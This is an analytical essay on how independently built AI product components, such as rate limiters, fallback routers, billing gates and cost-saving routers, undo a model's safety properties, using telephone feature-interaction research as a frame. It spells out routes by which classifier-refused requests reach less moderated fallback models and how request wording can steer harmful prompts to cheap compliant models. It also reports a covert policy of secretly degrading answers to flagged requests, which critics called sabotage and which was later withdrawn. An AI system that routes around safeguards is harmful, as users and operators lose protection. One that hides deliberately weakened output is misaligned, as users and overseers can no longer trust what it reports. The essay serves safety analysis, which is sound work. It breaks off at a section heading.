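# When independently built product components cancel an AI system's safety properties

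## Product stacks, safety properties and feature interactions

Companies that offer an AI assistant seldom connect users directly to a language model. They put other programs in between to count requests, check payment, choose which of several models will answer, and screen the text for dangerous content. The *product stack* is the model together with every component that a request passes through on its way in and out. Different people usually build these components for different purposes, and each component can pass its own tests while the assembled product does something its makers meant to rule out. Telephone engineers ran into this problem at the end of the 1980s, when they were adding functions to computer-controlled exchanges faster than they could check them against one another. They called it *feature interaction* and spent more than a decade developing methods to detect it. Those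 methods may also help AI companies, though a language model is much less predictable than a telephone switch.

The interactions that matter most in an AI product are those that break a *safety property*, a statement about what the system must never do, such as "The product never answers a disallowed request." *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past engineering disasters, stresses that a safety claim covers every situation the designers foresaw. A single counterexample therefore refutes the claim, and a good average score on a test set does not establish it. The paper also argues that only a whole system in its context of use, including people and organisations, can be safe, so calling a component safe means very little. That position is stronger than it needs to be. One can sensibly claim that a filter blocks what it should when it screens one particular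 model's traffic, but it is a mistake to treat that as a fact about the product.

### One request through the stack

Suppose a customer of an online shop types a question into the shop's AI assistant. The shop's software passes it to a gateway, a program that sits between an application and the companies that run the models. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the order of events in one widely used gateway.

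The gateway first checks that the request's key, a string of characters that identifies the account, is valid and within its budget. A *billing gate* is a component that decides what a user may reach based on payment or remaining quota. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes one that calculates each request's cost from the model's price and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), keeps a running total, and rejects further requests once the total reaches the limit. Customers can instead have requests over budget sent to a cheaper model. Cloudflare's example replaces Claude Opus 4.7, from the American developer Anthropic, with Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Zuplo (2026), another gateway firm, offers the same choice.

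The *rate limiter* comes next and rejects requests above a set number per period. LiteLLM counts requests and tokens per minute, with separate counts for the whole server, the key, the user and the user's team. These limits are meant to share capacity and stop one busy customer from crowding out the rest.

The *router* then picks the model. LiteLLM's router also handles failures, in two nested steps. The inner step retries the request on another running copy of the same model. If that fails, the outer step moves the request to a different group of models from a list the operator wrote. Sending a request to another model after the first one fails or declines is called a *fallback*. Cloudflare's *Dynamic routing* lets an operator draw the whole path as a flow chart. For example, the chart can send paying and non-paying users to different models, and send requests over a rate or budget limit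 to a fallback.

The *moderation layer* is the first component to screen what the customer wrote. It consists of classifiers or rules outside the model that check inputs, outputs or the calls a model makes to other software. Many firms call them guardrails. A moderation layer can sit in the gateway, like the one described in Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, which uses Llama Guard 3 8B, a small classifier model from Meta. The developer of the main model can also run one. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated classifiers run on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Depending on the subject, a flagged request either stops there or goes to a less capable model, which has its own safety systems.

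The model itself comes last. *Model policy* is what its developers have trained or instructed it to do and to refuse. It is easy to confuse with moderation from the outside, because the two can look the same. Anthropic's programming interface, for example, gives the same stop reason, "refusal", whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself declined, and a programmer has to read a further field to learn which classifier fired. A *refusal* is therefore any declined request, and it helps to specify who or what declined it. A model keeps what it learned in training wherever it is used, but a classifier protects only the traffic that somebody has routed through it.

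That second kind of protection can matter a lot. Understanding AI's June 2026 article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Claude Fable 5 without its safeguards has the same hacking capabilities as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the general public. For biology, Anthropic relies on "smaller, automated AI systems" to detect risky tasks, and those requests then go to Opus 5. Fable 5's fitness for release therefore depends largely on the parts around the model.

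### Who builds the parts

One moderation check can involve several organisations. Cloudflare's documentation explains that Meta trained the classifier, Cloudflare runs it, and the customer decides whether the gateway should flag, ignore or block each category of hazard. The gateway firm Kong sells a component, described in its *AI Lakera Guard Policy*, that sends prompts and answers to Lakera Guard, a separate moderation service, before letting them through. Billing may involve yet another company, such as the payments firm Stripe, whose guide *Bill for LLM tokens* is for applications that want to charge their own users for AI use.

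Routers can also offer a wide range of models. OpenRouter (2026), which runs a marketplace and gateway for models, reported in August 2026 that it was processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. It was reported to offer more than 400 models from over 80 providers when Stripe agreed to buy it that month. A developer who writes a fallback list on such a service is choosing among products whose makers have had no contact with one another and have different model policies.

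Components are also built separately within a single company. Cloudflare advertises that operators can change a route without touching the application's code, and that people outside the technical team can do it. Zuplo enforces its team-wide and gateway-wide spending limits outside each application's own chain of components, so the limits still apply if the application's owner reorders or disables parts of the chain. This design is sensible, and it implies that owners do make such changes, or at least that Zuplo expects them to. A stack may therefore be running in a different order a month after it was tested, and the people who tested the moderation layer may not know.

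### Two telephone cases

*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes telephone software as a base system plus features, B + F1 + F2 + F3 + ..., where each feature adds a function with its own purpose. Features became possible in the 1960s with the first computer-controlled switches, and customers subscribe to the ones they want. A feature corresponds to a component of a product stack.

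*Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a review of the field's first decade, starts with a customer who has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. When a second call comes in during a conversation, call waiting sounds a tone so that the customer can switch over, while call forwarding on busy sends the call to another number. The exchange can do only one of these, so one feature fails the customer even though neither has a fault. Somebody has to decide which feature takes precedence, but two teams that wrote the features without talking to each other may not have done so.

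The other case involves three people, A, B and C. A subscribes to originating call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to the numbers on a list, and C is on the list. B subscribes to call forwarding on busy, with C as the destination. When A calls B and B's line is busy, the network forwards the call and connects A to C. If the network does not forward the call, A's screening holds but B's forwarding does not work. Calder and colleagues regard such interactions as very difficult to detect, because the features belong to different customers and may act at different stages of a call and in different places in the network. Testing either A's or B's line on its own, however thoroughly, would not reveal the problem.

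Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, shows that changing the order in which the network applies screening and forwarding replaces one failure with another. If screening runs first, a teenager can use forwarding to defeat the screening that his parents set up. If forwarding runs first, the network fails a customer who has blocked long-distance calls from his own phone and forwards his incoming calls to a friend's house in the next town, because it blocks every one of them. Bredereke traces both failures to a change of meaning. Before forwarding existed, the party a caller dialled was also the party who answered, so the designers of screening had no reason to distinguish them. Forwarding separated the two, but nobody revised the features that relied on the old notion of a call.

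### Why the problem became acute around 1990

At first, engineers worked through feature interactions one by one. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), from Bell Labs, describes a procedure in which engineers take a new service they understand well and consider, feature by feature, how it should behave with the existing ones. For instance, automatic callback rings a caller back when a busy line comes free. It should not start if the busy party has call waiting and no other caller is already waiting, because a second call can still get through.

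That works as long as few new features are added. Griffeth and Lin (1993) write in *Extending telecommunications systems* that finding the interactions between one particular pair of features can be easy, and that the difficulty lies in having to add many new features quickly. A hundred features make 4,950 pairs, and checking for interactions that appear only among three features at once adds 161,700 triples. According to Bredereke, telephone exchanges came to hold hundreds of features.

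The hurry came from competition. After the break-up of AT&T in 1984, regional telephone companies in the United States bought equipment from several suppliers and wanted new services to sell. They hoped to introduce those services faster through the *intelligent network*, a design that moved the logic of new services out of the individual exchanges. *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993) gives the design's goal as quicker introduction of features in a "multisupplier competitive environment", and names feature interaction as one major roadblock. Cameron and colleagues worked mainly at Bellcore, the research company that the regional firms shared. *Feature interaction analysis in the Advanced Intelligent Network* (McConnell, Nilson and Silverstein, 1993), written at Bell Atlantic, one of the regional firms, also calls the analysis of interactions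 a major obstacle to deploying services rapidly. The first international workshop on feature interaction met in 1992.

Deregulation then made things worse in a way that more staff could not fix. As governments obliged the established operators to open their networks to outside firms, Calder and colleagues expected many independent providers to rush to market, none willing to disclose how their services worked. Nobody would be able to list all the services on the network, let alone compare them pair by pair. Much of this was still a forecast in 2002, and they note that the intelligent network itself never delivered the independent providers its designers intended. But the reasoning is sound, and a shop that builds its assistant from a bought gateway, an outside moderation service and a rented model is in that position from the first day.

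### The formal definition

Engineers often used a loose definition, which Bredereke quotes: an interaction occurs when the use of one feature alters the behaviour of another. For checking by machine one needs something tighter, and Calder and colleagues give it. Let F1 and F2 be two features, each running on the basic telephone service. Let p1 be a property that F1 should have, and p2 a property that F2 should have. Write F1 ⊨ p1 for "F1 satisfies p1", and F1 ⊕ F2 for the two features in combination. Suppose that

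F1 ⊨ p1 and F2 ⊨ p2.

There is an interaction if it is *not* the case that

F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ p1 ∧ p2,

that is, if the combination fails to satisfy both properties together.

For the screening example, p1 is "A's calls never reach C" and p2 is "a call to B while B is busy goes to C". Screening alone satisfies p1 and forwarding alone satisfies p2, but no combination can satisfy both when A calls B while B is busy. Applying the definition doesn't require deciding which feature is at fault, only checking whether the properties that held for each feature alone still hold once the features are combined.

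Adding a feature can make something false that was true of the smaller system. Ordinary logic is different, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add another premise, a property logicians call monotonicity. Calder and colleagues treat this difference as one of the main things the field learned. They also repeat Hoover and Rochefort's remark that a major cause of interactions is correctness that was "accidental" to begin with. Screening fits this description. It kept A from reaching C only because, at the time, every call ended at the number the caller had dialled.

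The definition has two limits. It covers only the properties somebody thought to write down, so it misses interactions that break an unstated expectation. It also does not separate bad interactions from good ones. Zave insists that many are good, and that most of the literature wrongly assumes the opposite. Her example is a telephone system with several ways of treating a busy line (voice mail, forwarding, trying again later) and a rule that only the highest-priority treatment applies. Adding a new treatment at the top of the order stops an older one from acting. This counts as an interaction because the older treatment no longer does what its own description requires, but it is what the designers wanted. Zave does name a kind that is always bad, which is a combination that violates a well-established principle of the whole system. She adds that telephony had few such principles. Most AI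 products have at least one, which is that they must not answer disallowed requests.

### Cancellation, bugs and blind spots

A *cancellation* is a feature interaction in which a safety property that holds with one component alone fails when another is added. In the notation above, M ⊨ p but not M ⊕ X ⊨ p, where p is a safety property and X is the other component. The screening case is a cancellation because "A's calls never reach C" is a safety property, meaning it specifies what must never happen. Call waiting with call forwarding is an interaction but not a cancellation, because each feature is supposed to do something and one of them is prevented from doing so.

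Removing the other component and resending the same request distinguishes a cancellation from an ordinary bug. If the property still fails, the fault lies in the remaining component. Cloudflare's spend limits have a documented weakness of this kind. The gateway records a request's cost only after the request finishes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the budget. This happens with no other component involved, and Cloudflare could fix it within the spend limit. Bredereke similarly distinguishes whether software conforms to its requirements from how services that "work perfectly well on their own" behave together.

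Two protective layers that share a blind spot also do not cancel each other. For example, two classifiers may both miss a harmful request in a language that was rare in their training data. Each would have missed it alone, so neither undid the other's protection. Better training data may fix a blind spot, but it does not help when the classifier was already accurate and the product now handles some requests without running it.

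Two papers from 2026 prove that making each component safe does not, in general, make the combined system safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) has the simpler construction. One AI agent has capability *a*, another has capability *b*, and having both gives access to a forbidden capability *c*, so the pair can reach *c* although neither agent can alone. The example needs only three capabilities and one "and" rule, which a diagram that links capabilities only two at a time cannot represent. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for programs. For any program *q*, there are two other programs that do what *q* does when the output of one feeds the other, though neither does it alone. The paper notes that a monitor that read every agent's context would help, but the agents may belong to different parties with different safety mechanisms.

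These results show that passing tests on every component does not guarantee a safe product, however good the components are. But they are narrower than their titles suggest. They concern harmless parts that together achieve something harmful, whereas in a cancellation one part removes a protection that another part supplied. They also do not show how often either happens in products people use.

### A small example stack

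A small invented stack makes the definitions easier to apply. It has two models, A and B, and four surrounding components of the kind that gateway firms sell. Telephone-era researchers would have inspected its components in pairs, built a formal model of the combination, or watched for conflicts while it ran.

The example deliberately makes the unrealistic assumption that the moderation layer M makes no mistakes. With only M and A in the stack, no disallowed request gets an answer. Real classifiers do err. When Fable 5 was new, a writer at Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. The example excludes such errors so that no failure in it can be blamed on a poor classifier. The guarantee depends on M, not on the model policy of A or B.

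| Part | What it does | Its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| A, the large model | Answers requests | Give the best answers available |
| B, the small model | Answers requests, with no moderation layer | Give acceptable answers cheaply |
| M, the moderation layer on A | Checks the requests that reach A and the answers A produces | Ensure that no disallowed request gets an answer |
| L, the rate limiter | Rejects requests to A above two a minute, before M runs | Keep A from overloading |
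| F, the fallback | Resends to B the requests that L has rejected | Get users an answer when A is unavailable |
| G, the billing gate | Sends accounts with no quota left to B | Stop those accounts from running up costs on A |

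## Rate limits and fallback models that answer refused requests

Suppose a user of the example stack sends three requests within a minute, and the last one is disallowed. The rate limiter L admits two requests a minute to the large model A, so it rejects the third before the moderation layer M can check it. The safety property still holds, because a rejected request gets no answer. But the fallback F then resends the request to the small model B, which has no moderation layer, and B answers it. L kept A from overloading, F got the user an answer, and M let no disallowed request past it. The failure is a cancellation because each component did its job, and removing either L or F would leave the disallowed request unanswered.

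A refusal can also set off a fallback directly:

1. The request reaches a model whose classifier flags it, and the model's provider sends back a refusal in place of an answer.
2. The router checks the response against its list of failures. If the list includes refusals, the router handles this one as it would handle a crashed server.
3. The router sends the same request, unchanged, to the next model on the operator's list.
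4. That model's own safeguards apply, if it has any. If they let the request through, the user receives an answer and may never learn that another model declined.

In the example stack, M never ran on the disallowed request. Here the classifier ran and correctly flagged the request, but the router discarded that result and sent the request to the fallback model. A more sensitive classifier would not help, because the router would send every extra request it flagged to the fallback model too.

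Let R1, R2, ..., Rn be the sets of requests that n different models, each with its safeguards, refuse. A product that answers only when all n sets of safeguards allow the request refuses the union, R1 ∪ R2 ∪ ... ∪ Rn, so adding a check can only add refusals. A product that tries one model after another until it gets an answer refuses only the intersection, R1 ∩ R2 ∩ ... ∩ Rn, so adding a fallback model can only remove refusals. If the last model is unprotected, the product refuses nothing. Suppose two classifiers each miss 1 disallowed request in 100, independently of each other. If a request must pass both, 1 disallowed request in 10,000 gets through. If the second classifier instead guards a fallback model, a miss by either is enough, and 1 − 0.99², or about 2 in 100, get through. Shared blind spots would bring both figures closer to 1 in 100.

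When a model declines in ordinary prose, the router treats the refusal as a normal answer and passes it on to the user. A fallback model can answer a refused request only if the refusal came in a form that software can recognise, and such refusals typically come from classifiers.

### What counts as a failure

OpenRouter, the model marketplace, has the broadest rule. A developer lists models in order of preference, and by default any error can move the request to the next one. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* gives four examples: a request too long for the model, a rate limit, downtime, and "moderation flags for filtered models". A request can therefore reach the fallback model because the first model was busy or because a moderation check flagged it. OpenRouter also lists "moderation refusals" as a trigger, but does not explain whether it recognises Claude's refusals, which Anthropic delivers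 as normal responses rather than errors.

OpenRouter's sample code lists the latest Claude Sonnet first and the model gryphe/mythomax-l2-13b second. A single community developer, Gryphe, made MythoMax by merging two earlier community models with a technique he calls "highly experimental". OpenRouter's *MythoMax 13B* describes it as a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, released in July 2023 and good at "rich descriptions and roleplay". MythoMax was still processing 1.39 billion tokens a week on OpenRouter in June 2026.

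MythoMax's safeguards appear to be slight. Gryphe's description covers the merging technique and writing quality, not safety. AI/ML API, which sells access to the model, advertises it as uncensored and recommends it for scenes that Claude's filter would stop. An advertisement is weak evidence, and this one doesn't establish how often MythoMax declines requests. Still, developers copy sample code, and anyone who copies this example sets up a fallback from a carefully moderated model to one that a reseller promotes for its lack of moderation. The pairing itself may mean very little, since MythoMax is cheap and well known, and the question in the sample code is "What is the meaning of life?"

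LiteLLM's gateway has separate fallback settings for different errors. *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes one for content-policy refusals, another for requests that exceed a model's length limit, and a general one for all remaining errors, such as rate limits. LiteLLM also translates different providers' refusals into a single type of error, so one rule covers them all. An operator can therefore send a busy model's requests to another model and decide separately what happens after a refusal. This improves on a single list of errors, but LiteLLM's examples all use the refusal setting to get refused requests answered. In one, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, refuses a request, and the gateway sends it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

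To test the content-policy fallback, LiteLLM suggests sending a request that the first provider rejects on policy grounds. In the sample configuration, the fallback model's stand-in reply is "This works!" The test succeeds if the fallback model answers, so passing it means undoing the first provider's refusal.

Leaving the content-policy setting empty may not prevent a fallback model from answering refused requests. When a request is too long and no length rule matches it, LiteLLM uses the general fallback list, and operators should check whether it does the same for content-policy errors. Rate limits also need attention, because other users' traffic may cause a request to go to a fallback model. One sample configuration pauses a copy of a model for 30 seconds once it has failed more than three calls, and if every copy is paused, requests can go to the fallback. If the two models have different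 safeguards, the ones that apply depend on how busy the service is, and a test under light traffic would not show this.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a beta feature with a much narrower rule. Anthropic's servers retry a request on another Claude model only when a safety classifier has declined it. They return rate-limit, overload and server errors to the developer unchanged. An ordinary reliability component does almost the reverse, since it handles outages and doesn't need to act on refusals.

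Developers can let Anthropic pick the fallback model based on the category of the refusal, or name up to three models themselves. Each named model must be on Anthropic's published list of permitted targets for the requested model. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was the only permitted target for Claude Fable 5, according to the documentation for testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Some refusals have no recommended fallback. For example, if a model refuses a request to reproduce its internal reasoning, the default setting lets the refusal stand.

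Anthropic also returns the refusal if the fallback model has reached its own rate limit. It makes no further attempt, but includes a hint naming a model that the developer could try directly. Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough capacity, "or fallbacks degrade to refusals under load". Heavy traffic therefore leads to more refusals with this feature, whereas on OpenRouter it sends more requests to the next model on the list.

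| | OpenRouter | LiteLLM | Anthropic, server-side feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any error by default, including moderation flags | Separate settings for content refusals, excessive length and other errors | A classifier's decline only |
| Possible fallback models | Those the developer lists | Those the operator lists, from any provider | Those on Anthropic's list of permitted targets |
| First model over its rate limit | Next model gets the request | Next model gets the request, if the operator has set a general fallback | Developer gets the error |
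| Fallback model unavailable | Developer gets the fallback model's error | Next model on the list gets the request | The refusal stands |

Anthropic's restrictions apply only to this server-side feature. Anthropic also offers developers a software library and instructions for retrying refused requests from their own code. That code runs on the developer's machines, so Anthropic cannot stop it from sending a refused request to another company's model.

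### One parameter name, two meanings

Anthropic's API has a parameter called `fallbacks` that turns on the server-side feature. OpenRouter accepts requests in Anthropic's format, including a parameter with the same name and shape, but applies its own rules to it. Refusals, rate limits and downtime all trigger a fallback. OpenRouter documents this and notes that its parameter does not use Anthropic's feature.

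A team that moves an application from Anthropic to OpenRouter can still miss the difference. If the parameter holds a plain list of models, the code may keep running with little more than a new address. But requests over the rate limit, which used to return errors, now go to the next model, and Anthropic's list of permitted targets no longer restricts which models the team can choose. Code that sets extra options for each fallback model, such as a maximum answer length, fails at once with an error because OpenRouter accepts only the model's name, so the simplest code is the most likely to change its behaviour unnoticed. Call forwarding affected call screening in the same way in Bredereke's telephone example.

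### Conversations that stay with the fallback model

An application normally resends the earlier messages of a conversation with each new one, so a classifier that flagged a message once would tend to flag it again at every later turn. To avoid these repeated failures, Anthropic uses what it calls sticky routing. After a fallback, it records which model answered and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model, as long as they include the `fallbacks` parameter. The record contains the model's name and a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the conversation so far. It lasts about an hour and applies within one customer organisation. Anthropic does not guarantee the routing, so the requested model may start answering again at any time.

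The drawback is that the fallback model can also answer later, harmless requests. Suppose a student asks Fable 5 about viruses, a classifier flags the question, and Opus 5 answers it. The student then asks for help formatting a bibliography. Opus 5 answers that too, although Fable 5 would have had no reason to decline. A response normally contains a marker where one model takes over from another, but this one has none because no model declined anything on that turn. To see that Opus 5 answered, the developer has to check the name of the answering model or the usage record. The student gets a weaker model than the one requested, but no safety property fails, so this is a feature interaction and not a cancellation.

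Anthropic's apps have a similar rule. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the app notifies the user of the switch and the model picker then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. Users can switch back, but the message that caused the fallback may cause another if it is still in the conversation. The user may not have written that message, since the classifiers also read files and search results. Users can also turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

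Sticky routing also affects which safeguards apply. The requested model does not run on the later turns, so its classifiers presumably do not run either, leaving only the fallback model's own safeguards to handle anything dangerous.

### The June 2026 dispute over hidden safeguards

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it sent requests flagged by most of its new classifiers to Opus 4.8 and told the user. One exception was requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. In these cases, Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model," according to the original system card (Anthropic's safety document for the model), which Interconnects quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic would instead make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user, through methods that included altering the prompt and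 using steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

Users would have stayed on Fable 5 and received a deliberately weakened answer, so the argument that followed was not about an unannounced fallback. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described the policy as "secret sabotage".

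Anthropic backed down within about a day. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", according to a statement in Fortune (2026), and developers using the API would receive a reason. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on June 11. The restriction remained. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the openness but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

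As a side effect, the change allowed fallback rules to undo the safeguard. A router can only act on a refusal it can detect, and it could not detect the hidden safeguard. The visible one comes with a category code, `frontier_llm`, which a gateway can treat as a reason to try another model. Openness still seems worth that risk, because nobody can test a product properly if one of its components secretly degrades the answers, and users cannot report a false alarm they never learn about.

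### When a weaker model may answer

The best defence of falling back to another model after a refusal is that safeguards should fit the model they protect. Anthropic says they are "built to match the capabilities of a model". A model less capable than Fable 5 cannot help as much with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so it can safely answer some requests that Fable 5 should decline. It also has its own safeguards. And if users could have chosen the weaker model in the first place, the fallback doesn't give them access to anything new.

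Anthropic's cybersecurity tests support this. For its launch announcement, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with flagged requests blocked and no fallback, and the classifiers kept it from making any progress on the tasks. Anthropic reports that with the fallback on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. So the fallback restores some hacking ability to the product, but only as much as anyone could get by selecting Opus 4.8.

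The appropriate fallback model depends on the type of risk. Fable 5 now hands flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers, which can also pass requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 doesn't need similar classifiers for biology, because it is worse than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's and made Opus 5 its fallback.

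Fallbacks soften each refusal, but they can also help keep a strict safeguard in place by making a broad classifier more tolerable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that many would be harmless, and estimates that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the harmless requests had ended in a bare refusal, Anthropic would have been under more pressure to narrow the classifier too early.

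This defence works only if somebody has compared the models on each danger and keeps the comparison up to date. In the June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Fable 5 was the only model whose classifiers returned refusals of this kind, but by November there were six. Anthropic can adjust its recommended fallbacks as its models improve, but an operator choosing among hundreds of models from many companies has no such comparison. The next model on a price list may have weaker safeguards than the one that refused and also be better at biology.

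A weak model can write harassment or encourage self-harm about as well as a strong one, so not all harms grow with capability. MythoMax, the fallback in OpenRouter's sample code, is a small model from 2023 that is unlikely to help anyone design a virus, so it is close to harmless as a fallback for biology requests. But it could completely undo Claude's refusal to write abusive or sexual text.

Streaming, which shows the user an answer as the model writes it, complicates the argument further. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, the text already sent remains and the fallback model continues from it, so the finished answer is partly the stronger model's work. How much this matters depends on how early the classifier stops Fable 5. Without streaming, Anthropic discards the partial text and the fallback model starts afresh.

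### Two possible safety properties

Whether a fallback from Fable 5 to Opus counts as a cancellation depends on what the product has promised. Consider two properties:

- p1: no request that Fable 5's classifiers flag gets an answer.
- p2: no user obtains Fable 5's dangerous capabilities.

Let M be Fable 5 with its classifiers, and assume for simplicity that they make no mistakes. Then M satisfies both p1 and p2. Let X be a fallback to Opus that starts afresh after each refusal. M ⊕ X fails p1, because Opus answers some of the flagged requests, but it still satisfies p2. The fallback is therefore a cancellation for anyone who cares about p1, and an interaction that works as its designers intended for anyone who cares about p2.

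Replacing X with a fallback to an equally capable model that has no classifiers makes both properties fail. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, available only to selected partners, is such a model, but in June it was not a permitted fallback target for Fable 5. The list of permitted targets therefore helps to enforce p2 but not p1.

For a general assistant, p2 is a sensible promise about biology. A school that offers pupils a homework assistant probably wants something like p1, because it doesn't want any model to answer certain questions. It can get this by leaving the fallback off, which is the default in Anthropic's API. The apps switch models by default.

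Anthropic's guide for developers is mostly about a different failure, requests that go unanswered. It advises developers to configure a fallback for every request and to raise an alert when refusals outnumber the answers from fallback models. It warns that a shared setting can "silently leave a request unprotected", meaning unprotected from going unanswered. A safety reviewer who searched an application for "unprotected" requests in this sense would find the ones where the refusal stands.

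## Billing gates and quotas that change which safeguards apply

A request can go to a different model even when nothing has failed and no classifier has flagged it. AI companies often reserve their best models for customers who pay more, and some switch a customer to a smaller model once a quota runs out. A billing gate that does this is meant to control costs, but it also determines which safeguards apply, because these depend on the model. In the example stack, G sends requests from accounts with no quota left to model B, which is unmoderated.

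### Downgrades in ChatGPT

OpenAI changed the rules for ChatGPT several times during 2026. In March, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT moved paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. By June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Go and Plus subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours and then got a mini model until the limit reset. A long conversation could therefore switch models partway through, and the two models might not refuse the same requests.

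In August, OpenAI dropped the limit on text chats for free users and began making GPT-5.6 Luna the default on the Free and Go plans, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in its family. The plan now determines which model these users get from their first message. This makes the product easier to test, because the model no longer depends on how much someone has already written that day.

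Subscribers to more expensive plans can still reach usage limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that when customers on the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically moves them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. When users reach a limit on Thinking, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model", which OpenAI does not name.

This evidence does not show that a downgrade in ChatGPT weakens a safeguard. OpenAI says some of GPT-5.6's protections are trained into the model and others are real-time checks and monitoring. Switching models changes the trained protections, but the checks may be much the same across ChatGPT. As with fallbacks, a downgrade matters most for harms that a weak model can cause as well as a strong one. Testers should at least repeat their safety tests on whichever model a user gets after reaching a limit.

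OpenAI notes that ChatGPT's choice of model "can still switch automatically for safety". The quota and safety components may then select different models for the same message, and somebody has to decide which selection applies if the user has no quota for the safer model. Telephone engineers had to settle the same kind of question for call waiting and call forwarding.

### Where cost-saving routers send harmful requests

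A quota counts messages without regard to what they contain. A cost-saving router instead examines each request and tries to send the easy ones to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, write its goal as finding the routing rule R that maximises

λQ(R) − C(R),

where Q is the quality of the answers, C is their cost, and λ sets how much quality matters relative to cost. Safety has no term of its own. A router can take a model's refusals into account only if whoever measured quality did so.

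Kassem and colleagues tested whether routers send harmful requests to expensive or cheap models. They used three open-source routers trained on 120,000 synthetic examples and about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They gave these routers 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard test set, with GPT-4o as the expensive model and Mistral-7B as the cheap one. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon.

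| Router | Expensive model | Cheap model | Harmful prompts sent to the expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B | 4% |
| BERT classifier | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B | 8% |
| Language-model classifier | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B | 48% |
| Amazon, for Meta's models | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 69.3% |
| Amazon, for Anthropic's models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku | 10% |

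The matrix factorisation router sent 48 of the 50 harmful prompts to Mistral-7B, whereas random routing would have sent about half. Mistral-7B complied with every harmful prompt in the study, while GPT-4o complied with none of them in plain form. Adding this router to a product that used only GPT-4o would therefore have raised compliance with the plain harmful prompts from 0% to 96%, cancelling nearly all of GPT-4o's protection against them. The same router sent all the simple arithmetic and programming questions to GPT-4o, the more expensive model, although Mistral-7B could have answered them equally well.

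Kassem and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. One plausible explanation, which they did not test, is that people comparing two chatbots rarely vote for a refusal. A router trained on those votes would then learn that the expensive model is little better on harmful requests, even though that model is safer because it declines them.

The numbers are mainly of historical interest. The study used only 50 prompts and old models, and a cheap model that refuses nothing is close to the worst case. Even GPT-4o complied with 60% of the prompts when the researchers rewrote them using persuasion techniques. The figure for Amazon's Meta router cannot be a share of 50 prompts, so it may combine several versions of each prompt. Amazon's Anthropic router sent 90% of the harmful prompts to Claude 3 Haiku, which would matter little if Haiku refused them, but the study gives compliance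 rates only for GPT-4o and Mistral-7B.

Operators can also change a router's behaviour with a single setting, the threshold for sending a request to the expensive model. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the expensive model's share of one set of mathematics questions from 100% to 0%. Kassem and colleagues did not repeat this with harmful prompts. Still, a safety test at one threshold is weak evidence about safety at another, and the person who adjusts the threshold to save money may not know that a safety test depended on it.

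A router that reads the user's text gives the user some influence over which model it picks. *RerouteGuard* (2026) tested four routers and found that the wording of a harmful request could change which model received it. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends routing on information the application controls, such as task type and account tier, with a fixed list of safety overrides. This stops users from changing the model by rewording a request. But routing by account tier is a billing gate, so customers on a cheap plan still get the cheap model's safeguards unless the override list sends their dangerous requests to a model with stronger ones.

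### The Grok paywall

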